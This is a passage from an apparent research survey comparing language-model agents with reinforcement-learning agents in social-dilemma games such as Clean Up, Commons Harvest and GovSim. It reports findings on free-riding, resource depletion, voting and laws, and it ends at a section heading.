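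Judging from the logs, some of the failures seem to have had little to do with willingness to cooperate. Agents lost track of their goals, and contestants complained that agents' actions often didn't match what they had said. In one haggling scenario, an apple seller said she had paid two coins per apple, then offered them for one and a half and later came down to one and a quarter. If her claim was true, she was selling at a loss. A language model that Smith and colleagues used to assess the logs praised her flexibility and described the result as a "pragmatic agreement". She may have been bluffing about what she paid, but the episode shows that fluent conversation can easily be mistaken for skilled bargaining.

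### Compared with Melting Pot

The text version tests forms of cooperation that Melting Pot lacked. A player in Clean Up can't promise to clean the river tomorrow if someone else does it today. An elder in State Formation can offer joint patrols but must then persuade the villagers to support them. Promises, threats and excuses are a large part of how people cooperate, and a language model can use them without first learning a language by trial and error.

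Exact rules are harder to keep in text. In Commons Harvest, anyone can look up the chance that an apple grows back, but in Concordia the game master may give the same action different results in different runs. This makes it harder to check that a situation really is a social dilemma. Chan and colleagues had trouble with this even in situations a few sentences long. Smith and colleagues built the distinction between cooperating and defecting into their substrates, but they don't report Schelling diagrams or other measured payoff curves to confirm the incentives.

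Repeating a test also takes more computing power, because both the characters and the game master need calls to a language model. The hidden test had 14 scenarios, compared with 51 in 2023. Contestants received $33,000 in computing support, yet 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey said limited computing power had held them back.

The largest loss is that the agents don't learn from rewards. Gemma 2's network stayed fixed, and the agents improved because people read the logs and rewrote the scaffolds. The contest therefore couldn't show how cooperation develops from rewards, one of the main questions in the earlier experiments. In this respect, the scaffolds resemble the hand-written rules that won in 2023, though they leave more decisions to the model.

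Smith and colleagues are cautious about how far their results generalise. Several contestants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, so the low average may partly reflect agents fitted too closely to the public examples. The average also comes from a single small model, Gemma 2, which was released in 2024 and sometimes failed to produce any relevant output. The score of 0.426 therefore reflects what scaffolds could achieve with that model and is little evidence about language models in general.

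### Evidence from stronger models

Researchers have since tested much stronger models, but not on the contest's 14 hidden scenarios, so we don't know how those models would score there. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied teams in which an agent loses nothing by helping another and gains nothing by refusing, so there is no social dilemma. They explicitly told eight frontier models to cooperate and still found two kinds of failure. Some models weren't competent enough at the task, and clear protocols roughly doubled their performance. Others could have helped but didn't, and a small incentive to share improved their results. On this evidence, a stronger model would probably fix some of the problems seen with Gemma 2, such as losing track of a goal, but wouldn't necessarily make the agents more helpful.

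*CoopEval* (2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar partners. It compares four ways of supporting cooperation between language models in social dilemmas: repeating the game, tracking reputations, letting a mediator decide for the players, and signing contracts that make payments depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repetition also produced cooperation, but much less when the partners kept changing. Melting Pot's prosocial agents had likewise often done well with familiar partners and badly with strangers. The cause may be different, because those agents had trained together for a billion steps, while a language model in a repeated game can rely only on the record of earlier rounds.

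### How far language models displaced trained agents

Smith and colleagues write that early work focused on cooperation emerging from reinforcement learning, and that language models' growing abilities have "shifted the field's interest" towards agents that cooperate in human settings. They are well placed to notice such a change, but they also helped bring it about, and they don't support the claim with a count of papers.

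Funding points the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's early grants included support for Jakob Foerster's laboratory in Oxford, for work mainly on deep multi-agent reinforcement learning. In 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind and other funders in a $10 million call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, about agents that different people or companies deploy on shared digital infrastructure. The foundation's guidelines for the call exclude "toy systems", which might well include small agents trained to clean a simulated river. But the call is weak evidence about the rest of the field, because a call about the safety of deployed agents would naturally favour research on such systems.

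Work on trained agents has continued. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained agents on six Melting Pot substrates, a contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* used four Melting Pot games, and SocialJax appeared. Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* followed in 2026. Google DeepMind released version 2.4.0 of Melting Pot in December 2024, according to RepositoryStats' *google-deepmind / meltingpot* page, and Ecosyste.ms recorded another code update in August 2025. This activity is modest, but researchers evidently hadn't abandoned the suite.

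Some of the interest in Concordia comes from uses other than replacing Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* (2025) presents it as a tool for storytelling and social science as well as for evaluating AI. In 2026, researchers at the United Nations University released a version for running social simulations without writing code. At least one paper has used both approaches: *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares trained agents with Concordia agents in a simulated economy.

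Language models replaced trained agents in the field's best-known contest and drew much of the attention of the people who had built Melting Pot. The evidence suggests that research on trained agents continued elsewhere alongside the newer work. The contest organisers changed the agents and the games at the same time, so their results can't show whether language models would behave differently from trained agents in Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

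## Running language models in the same games

Language models are easier to compare with trained agents when they play Clean Up and Commons Harvest themselves than when they play Concordia's written situations. Four checks help to decide whether a finding about trained agents carries over:

- Same incentives. An agent should gain by defecting in about the same situations in both versions of the game.
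- Same measure. The experiments should report comparable numbers, such as the apples each agent collected. A model's answer about what it would do is no substitute.
- Same direction. Whatever raised or lowered cooperation among trained agents should do the same among language models.
- Same cause. The result should come about for the same reason.

A finding that passes the checks on incentives, measure and direction has carried over to language models in that game. The cause of the behavior matters for predicting what will happen in other games. In Gathering, for example, trained agents fired more when apples were scarce because firing left them more apples. A language model might fire more because it has read many stories in which scarcity leads to fighting. If the rules changed so that firing no longer paid, agents trained under the new rules would have no reason to fire, but the language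 model might still do so.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, a language model has been trained on text about the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource, and probably on text about Clean Up itself. If it leaves the last apple on a tree, it may have worked out from the rules that waiting will yield more apples, or it may be repeating a familiar moral, and the apple count can't distinguish the two.

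The prompt also reveals much about the game. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues told the language models that cleaning helps everyone and that apples go to whoever gets there first, which is most of the dilemma. Some agents trained by reinforcement learning may never have discovered that cleaning makes apples grow, even after a billion steps.

A model may also respond to the words in the prompt rather than the incentives. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes an extreme case in which a four-billion-parameter model controlled seven agents in Clean Up without any training on the game. It chose the action named FIRE_CLEAN in 95.8% of 5,250 calls, even when the prompt reported no dirt in view, and it never turned to face the dirt. The agents earned nothing, but counting their cleaning shots would have made them look very cooperative.

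Larger models can have the same weakness. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When the models had to reply with just the name of an action, they cooperated in every round. They no longer did so when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", although the payoffs were the same. The models also cooperated much less when they reasoned step by step before choosing, so the effect of the labels may be weaker in models that reason at length.

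*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number substantially changed how much five commercial language models cooperated, even though it leaves the incentives unchanged. With no payoff above 1, all five cooperated more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative. The size of rewards can also affect trained agents, as the *Melting Pot 2.0* results suggested, but it does so through their learning rule.

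Experimenters can test whether wording affects a language model's behaviour by renaming the objects and actions in a game while keeping the payoffs the same. If the behaviour changes, the words were at least part of the cause.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Commons Harvest

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, an early direct test, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) adapted Melting Pot's Commons Harvest for language models. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reading the map as a grid of symbols, so they wrote a program that described each nearby object in a sentence with its coordinates. GPT-4 chose actions such as going to a position, immobilising a named player or exploring, and the program worked out the individual steps. GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

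Three agents shared six apple trees for up to 100 rounds. They were told that apples grow back faster near other apples and that a stripped patch stays bare. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five conditions. In one condition, the agents had no assigned personality. In the other four, they were told to be either cooperative or selfish, with or without an explanation of what that meant in this game.

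Agents without a personality earned the most, followed by those told to be selfish. Agents told to be cooperative earned the least. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to how often the agents attacked one another. A hit removed a player for five steps, which reduced the competition at a tree. The cooperative agents were reluctant to fire, and seem to have taken cooperation to mean not attacking anyone. But they were no more careful with the trees, since agents in all five conditions moved towards the last apple on a tree about equally often.

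In another test, two language-model agents shared the map with two of Melting Pot's greedy, aggressive bots. The bots earned more on average, even though they could move only once for every two moves the agents made. The agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit, but the bots attacked almost five times as often. The agents coped better with a selfish player when the researchers identified that player. In a group told that one member, Pedro, was selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him.

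The experiment used the same measure as Melting Pot, focal per-capita return. The incentives were similar but not identical, because the language models moved faster than the bots and a hit had a milder effect than in the original game.

The results only partly match those from reinforcement learning. Melting Pot's prosocial agents collected three to four times as many apples as selfish ones when they played among themselves, whereas the GPT agents told to be cooperative collected fewer than those told to be selfish. But attacks helped sustain the GPT agents' harvest, as they had for Perolat and colleagues' trained agents in 2017.

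The causes were probably different even where the results agree. The trained agents had learned from reward to remove their rivals, while the GPT agents' willingness to fire depended on a word in their instructions. For the same reason, telling a model to cooperate is a poor equivalent of training it on the group's reward. The GPT models are several generations old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

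### Hidden rules in OpenSocialJax

Guo and colleagues published a much larger test in October 2026. They made prior knowledge less useful by hiding some of the rules and drawing new ones for each episode.

OpenCleanup is a version of Clean Up in which waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into medium, then light, before they can clear it. They pick up tools at four kinds of station, and what their beam does depends on the last two tools they picked up and the order. For example, picking up tool 2 and then tool 0 might clear light green waste, while the reverse order might do nothing. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs have any effect, so there are 16!/9!, or 57,657,600, possible sets of rules.

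In OpenHarvest, based on Commons Harvest, apples ripen in three stages. Which stage is worth the most points, and which lets the tree recover fastest, depends on the apple's colour and changes between episodes. In one game, a cyan apple was worth 1 point when unripe, 0.25 when ripe and 0.5 when overripe. The prompt explained that a patch stays bare for the rest of the trial once an agent strips it.

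The eight models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and five open models. In the main experiment, five copies of one model formed a team and played five trials under the same hidden rules. The agents could not communicate or see one another's scores, so each could learn about the others only by watching them.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In OpenCleanup, its agents spent 31% of their steps in the first trial exploring, mostly by trying out tools, and ate their first apple after about 157 steps. In later trials they hardly explored and ate their first apple after about 47 steps. Almost every model improved from the first trial to the second, but several then got worse.

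### Fewer agents clean the river

To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues used the effective number of cleaners:

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste squares the team cleared. The effective number is 5 if all five agents clear the same number of squares and 1 if a single agent clears them all. Suppose the agents clear 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 squares. Their shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the squared shares add up to 0.3, and the effective number is about 3.3. If two agents later clear 80 and 20 squares and the others clear none, the effective number falls to about 1.5.

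The number fell over the five trials for nearly every model. A fall can mean that agents have started to free-ride or that they have divided the work sensibly, and the team's total cleaning helps to distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and their returns stayed high, which suggests specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

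The agents' notes support this reading. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without cleaning anything, while a teammate cleared 49 squares and ate none. The agents that benefited often wrote that they could leave the cleaning to others.

However, the measure counts cleared squares, so it apparently leaves out agents that only lighten dark waste for others to clear. A team with three agents that only lighten waste and one that clears it could score 1, even though four agents worked on the river.

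### Every orchard runs out

In OpenHarvest, no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Most models stripped the orchard early in every trial and earned little more than a simple program that ate apples as soon as it could. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Payoffs known by the last trial | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Average return |
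|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the payoffs as Claude's did, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the differences. Claude's agents waited more often for an apple to reach its best stage. Dividing the returns by the points per apple gives roughly 16 apples per agent for Claude and 14 per agent for each of the other models. Claude's lead therefore came mostly from better timing and partly from having more apples to eat.

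Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later trials. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents had concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, but they had no way to communicate, so they could not agree to wait.

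### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues also ran mixed teams, in which GPT-6-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each controlled one agent. In OpenCleanup, Claude's agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. But Claude's agent earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

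The researchers conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good to its own detriment. In at least one game, however, the agent had some help. According to its notes, three other agents reduced the waste and only one never cleaned.

In OpenHarvest, a mixed team that included Claude stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker models' own teams did, and Claude's return fell to the level of the others. Its agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. In one game it tried and failed to stop the worst offender with its beam. This contrast between the two games fits their structure, since a lone cooperator can usually achieve more in Clean Up than in Commons Harvest.

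All these results come from only three seeds per game. The decline in shared cleaning is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it appeared in most models. The mixed-team result is less certain, because it depends on one model's behavior in three episodes of each game.

The scaffold may have encouraged free-riding too. Before every move, the program showed each agent how many apples it had eaten in earlier trials and how many river squares it had seen others clear. It never showed the group's total. This record gives an agent good evidence that it can eat without cleaning, but little evidence of how much the team loses when it doesn't clean. None of the experiments varied the scaffold, so the size of this effect is unknown.

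### How the OpenSocialJax results compare

To check the incentives in OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, which compares the payoffs for cooperating and defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. GPT-6-Luna played both roles. They told cooperators to care about the whole group and defectors to care only about their own score. The game gave agents a reason to defect out of greed, meaning that an agent could earn more by defecting while others cooperated. It gave them no reason to defect out of fear, because a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of defectors. Clean Up had also given trained agents the greed incentive.

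OpenHarvest differed more from its original, the open Commons Harvest. Defecting earned a higher reward no matter how many others cooperated, whereas the diagram for trained agents in the original looked more like a stag hunt. Part of the difference may come from how GPT-6-Luna interpreted its roles. But if the games do differ in this way, the language models faced a harder dilemma than the trained agents did, which makes their failure to save the orchard less surprising.

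The two sets of experiments use related but different measures. Both report average returns, but apples in OpenHarvest have different values. An orchard's lifetime is the time when the last apple is eaten, while the older sustainability measure averages the times of all rewards.

The results are broadly similar. Self-interested agents of both kinds left the cleaning to others and took too many apples. But the language models kept doing some cleaning, while selfish trained agents in Clean Up typically scored zero.

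The causes may overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents overlooked how much cleaning contributed to their harvest because they saw only their own apples. Trained agents similarly struggle to connect a reward with a distant cause. But the language models had read in the prompt that cleaning makes apples grow, and some of their notes describe a deliberate decision to rely on others. Those notes went back into the prompt and could influence later choices, but they don't prove that the incentives caused the behaviour. The model may have been following a familiar account of what selfish players do. Hiding the tool recipes doesn't rule this out, because the prompt still included an explanation of the dilemma.

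### Writing the policy as code

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, so the model doesn't have to be called at every step. Víctor Gallego of Komorebi AI tried this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. The model receives a description of the game and writes a Python function that takes the state of the world and an agent's number and returns that agent's action. Ten agents play using this function. The model revises the function three times, each time after seeing the results.

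Gallego compared feedback that gave only the average reward per agent with feedback that also included Perolat and colleagues' four measures of how a group fares. The table shows the average total reward per step. The total can be negative because agents in this version of Clean Up lose a point for each cleaning shot.

| Game and model | First program | Revised with reward only | Revised with all measures |
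|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to how much the model can learn from the reward alone. In Clean Up, a group can earn the same low reward whether too few agents clean or too many do. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning and low equality suggests too much, so the model can use these measures to tell which way to correct its program. One program written with reward alone allowed only four of the ten agents ever to clean, while one written with all the measures sent more agents to the river as pollution rose. The gain for Gemini in Clean Up was 54%, but it is based on three runs per condition, and the ranges of the results overlap.

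The programs also did far better than a reinforcement learner, which scored −0.16 in Clean Up and 0.77 in Gathering. But that learner was a weak baseline, because it used a table of Q-values and trained for 1,000 episodes, or a million steps, compared with a billion steps in Melting Pot. The programs could also see the whole map, whereas agents in Melting Pot see only the area around them.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, May 2026) automated the design of the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the policy-writing model received. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote them, tested each change and kept those that raised the score. The score was the group's total reward in some runs and the reward of the worst-off agent in others. The Clean Up results below are averages over the runs in each condition.

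| Policy-writing model and goal | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, before the search | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before the search | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
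| Claude Sonnet 4.6, worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the coding agent aimed for total reward, it favoured fixed roles, and the permanent cleaners ended with large losses. When it aimed to help the worst-off agent, it introduced a way of sharing the work in all four runs, and in three of them this was a rota. In one version, an agent cleans if

(agent number + ⌊step/50⌋) mod 10 < 3

The agents are numbered 0 to 9. Agents 0, 1 and 2 clean for the first 50 steps, agents 9, 0 and 1 clean for the next 50, and so on. Over 1,000 steps, each agent cleans for 300. For Gemini, sharing the cleaning equally reduced the total reward by only about 1%.

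Prior knowledge almost certainly helped. The prompts in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* introduce the games as sequential social dilemmas and address the model as an expert in game theory. The coding agent's instructions suggested hints about cleaning as a public good and strategies from the literature, but did not mention a rota.

Both studies use the older social measures, so they pass that check, and their groups cooperate much better than selfish trained agents. But they fail the check on incentives because one program controls every agent, so no agent can gain by leaving the work to someone with a different program. Gallego acknowledges this, describing the task as a problem of joint coordination and scheduling. The programs show that a language model can plan well for a group, much as the winners of the 2023 contest did by hand, but they don't show that self-interested agents would follow the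 plan.

One way to restore the conflict is to let each player write its own program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes this set-up for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Each language model submits a program and can read its opponent's, so it may cooperate with a program that reciprocates or exploit one that doesn't.

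## Comparing the depletion of shared resources

Language models stripped every orchard in OpenHarvest, where they had no way to agree to wait. Trained agents in Harvest had also stripped their orchards once they learned to pick apples well. Most other experiments with language models and a common-pool resource have no map. Instead, each agent states how much it wants to take, and in many versions the agents can also talk.

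### The sustainable harvest in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced the best-known of these simulations, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and announces them, and the agents then discuss whatever they like. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. A run lasts 12 months unless fewer than 5 tons remain, in which case the stock collapses and the run ends early. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but in one the agents share a pasture for their sheep, and in the other a river that their factories pollute.

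The sustainable harvest is the most the group can take without starting the next month with less. If the stock is h and it grows by a factor g, this is the largest x for which

g(h − x) ≥ h

Since the fish double, g is 2 and the group can take half the stock. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 tons per agent.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. To refill the lake, the group can take only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16 instead of 20. The greedy agent therefore gains from overfishing even if it joins the others in cutting its catch the next month, although the group loses 10 tons. If all five take 20, the lake is empty after the first month.

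### Results from 2024 and 2025

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of the three versions. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the other models never reached the twelfth month, and several used up the resource in the first. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

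The researchers attributed the failures to poor foresight. When a model had to choose a harvest with no group to talk to, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in scores on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived.

Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Melting Pot's test of the same name is based on the same idea. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. However, the sentence also gave agents the sustainable harvest, already calculated, so they may have benefited from the number rather than from any moral reasoning.

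Discussion also reduced overuse. When the researchers removed it for the four models that had survived most often, overuse rose by 21–22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. More than half of what they said was negotiation, while excuses and punishment together made up about 1%.

In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing. A fifth agent then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average harvest per agent fell from 66 units to 35. Some groups coped with the newcomer. In one run, it took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

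*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of this work, using only the lake and running most of the original models three times each. The same models passed and failed as in the original study. Of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months, while five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake at once. When given the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini harvested exactly the sustainable amount for the whole year.

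They also mixed models in one group.

| Group | Average survival |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 months |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 months |

The GPT-4o-mini agents usually accepted a lower limit after the first discussion. But the first harvest comes before that discussion, so the group may already have taken too much. Even GPT-4-turbo, which had managed the lake perfectly when all the agents were copies of it, failed with one weaker partner.

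Curvo and colleagues then reversed the problem with a version in which agents share a house and have to remove the rubbish that piles up. It has the same mathematical structure as the lake, yet most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house livable for 12 months. Agents also began to discuss a rota, which they had never done when fishing. Household chores are a familiar subject in a model's training text, which probably helped. GovSim scores in general should therefore be interpreted with caution, because a model's restraint may depend on the story as much as on the numbers.

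### Newer models and unequal power

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in a similar game without discussion between the agents. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round, and each can take up to $30. GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini kept the pool going in every run, although GPT-4o-mini had emptied the lake in a month in the earlier game.

The temptation is much weaker in this game, though. An agent's payoff for the round is

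z/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4

where z is the amount it took. Taking another $3 adds 1 point but costs the agent 0.75 points of its own share in the remainder, so it gains only 0.25. In GovSim an agent gains the full value of every extra ton. The better results can't all be credited to better models.

Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, and has the same $30 limit. A "king" also chooses last, but can take everything that is left. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per condition.

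| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these collapses. In a separate quiz, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest every time. As king, it took 96% of what the others had left, ending both the game and its own income in the first round. Borah found only a weak connection between quiz scores and survival once one agent had more power than the rest. The models of 2024 may have lacked foresight, but a model can also fail to use the foresight it has.

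More recent models don't all do well, even with equal power and discussion. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the GovSim lake but required each agent to obtain 7 tons a round or drop out. A full lake can supply 10 tons each, so this is easy if the agents share. GPT-5.4 Mini kept all five agents alive in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in three runs out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and its lake collapsed after an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large 3 also failed every time, although its groups never overfished. Its agents starved because they caught too little, even though fish were plentiful.

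### Leaders, group rules and laws

Researchers have also given the agents institutions for making and enforcing group decisions.

Faulkner and colleagues added elections. Four of the eight agents are candidates, with assigned personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each of six cycles, the candidates write policies and the other agents vote. The winning policy then guides the harvest and the discussion, but the agents don't have to follow it. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups with no leader.

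Much of this gain seems to come from having a well-meaning leader, however the leader is chosen. With GPT-4o, groups without a leader lasted 1.9 cycles on average, groups with elected leaders 4.5, and groups with a permanent leader instructed to care about everyone 5.8. Groups with a permanent competitive leader lasted only 1.1. Voters mostly chose candidates who favoured the group, so elections protected them from a bad leader, but the harvest was less equal than under the permanent well-meaning leader.

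Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, were concerned that models might simply recall the right strategy from their training text. They didn't tell the agents how harvests turn into payoffs. Agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, see how a few others are doing, can pay to punish someone, and vote on a rule written in ordinary language. The stock also grows much more slowly than in GovSim. Its growth in one round is

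rR(1 − R/K)

where R is the stock after the harvest, K the lake's capacity and r the growth rate. Growth is greatest when the lake is half full. It is then 5% of capacity in the harsh setting (r = 0.2) and 15% in the rich one (r = 0.6), compared with 50% in GovSim.

The researchers removed parts of this system to see which ones mattered. Groups survived for 16.2 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about others' success, 17.6 with only that information, and 27.1 with only voting. Seeing who was doing well added little, perhaps because the agent doing best in the short run is often overfishing. Voting alone didn't help every model equally, and GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with it.

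In Rehm's simulation, the agents write their own laws as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. The law still binds agents who change their minds, unlike the agreements reached in GovSim.

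With a productive lake, laws raised the share of runs in which no one starved from 52.5% (21 of 40) to 75% (30 of 40). This large difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, laws raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%. A shared reserve of 100 tons at the start raised it to 27.5%, because agents then passed laws to distribute the reserve.

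### Comparison with trained agents

Trained agents and language models resemble each other partly because of how the resource shrinks and regrows. Suppose five agents take 12 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons. The remaining 40 tons double to 80. If they take 12 each again, 20 tons remain and double to 40, so in the third month they want 60 tons but find only 40. A steady catch 20% above the limit empties the lake in three months, whatever kind of agent is fishing. A collapse therefore shows that the group took too much, but gives little evidence of why.

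Greater ability initially made depletion worse among the trained agents, but it generally helped the language models. The agents trained in Harvest took too much only after they had become skilled. A language model can overharvest without any skill, because it can ask for 20 tons in its first reply, and in GovSim the more capable models generally lasted longer. If the two kinds of agent share a trait, it is probably short-sightedness. The best evidence for this is that Borah's kings destroyed a resource that would have kept benefiting them. But the similar behaviour probably has different causes, since the trained agents had learned from reward to pick apples quickly, while the language models had no such training in the game and could often state the better strategy.

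Excluding rivals is the behavior that carries over least well from trained agents to language models. The trained agents' harvest recovered when they learned to remove one another. GovSim's agents had no way to do this. Rehm's agents could expel someone by passing a law. Laws for immediate expulsion made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of laws that limited catches. One difference is that a trained agent can fire at a rival without the others' approval.

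The language models were also sensitive to how the decision was presented. Rehm took a single law and changed only when it would expel someone. The law received 8% approval when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. Many voters who approved the later expulsion mentioned it in their reasons, so they had understood the law. Reinforcement-learning agents whose games contain only apples and beams cannot show a similar effect.

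Greedy newcomers hurt both kinds of group, and here too the harm follows mostly from arithmetic. If a newcomer takes 30 tons from a full lake while the other four take their usual 10 each, the stock falls to 60. The group can then take 30 tons a month without shrinking it further, so if the newcomer takes 30 again, the others can't take any without reducing the stock. Any group that sticks to its habits will suffer, as Melting Pot's prosocial agents did when greedy strangers joined them in Commons Harvest. Unlike those agents, the language models could explain the problem to the newcomer and ask it to stop. This sometimes worked, although the newcomer in these experiments ran on a model that was open to persuasion.

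There is much less evidence on sanctions for language models than for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Those trained agents sustained their harvest less well without the beam, and in a later version of Harvest a single envious agent could protect the orchard with fines. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation fades faster once punishment stops, but they used simple rule-following agents, not language models. Rehm's laws could include fines, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of fines from that of catch limits or shared savings. It is therefore unclear whether punishment is as useful to language models. Agreement through discussion, a vote or a leader's policy has helped them most clearly.

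The agents in Harvest could not take that route because they had no language in which to propose a limit or promise to keep it. The language models in GovSim had another advantage, since they knew the size of the stock and how fast it grows. A fairer comparison would remove some of this help. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version of GovSim with neither discussion nor the universalization sentence, where agents can learn about one another only from past harvests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares language models' use of a shared energy supply with two calculated paths, one for a planner acting for the whole group and one for users who don't cooperate. If researchers made the same comparison for trained agents, they could tell whether both kinds of agent take more than self-interest alone would lead them to.

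## Comparing free-riding on public goods

When selfish trained agents left the river dirty in Clean Up, it was often unclear whether they were free-riding or had never learned what cleaning does. Most studies of language models and public goods avoid this problem by having each agent decide how much to give to a common pot and stating in the prompt what a contribution returns. The model doesn't have to discover the rules, though it may still misread them.

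### The standard game

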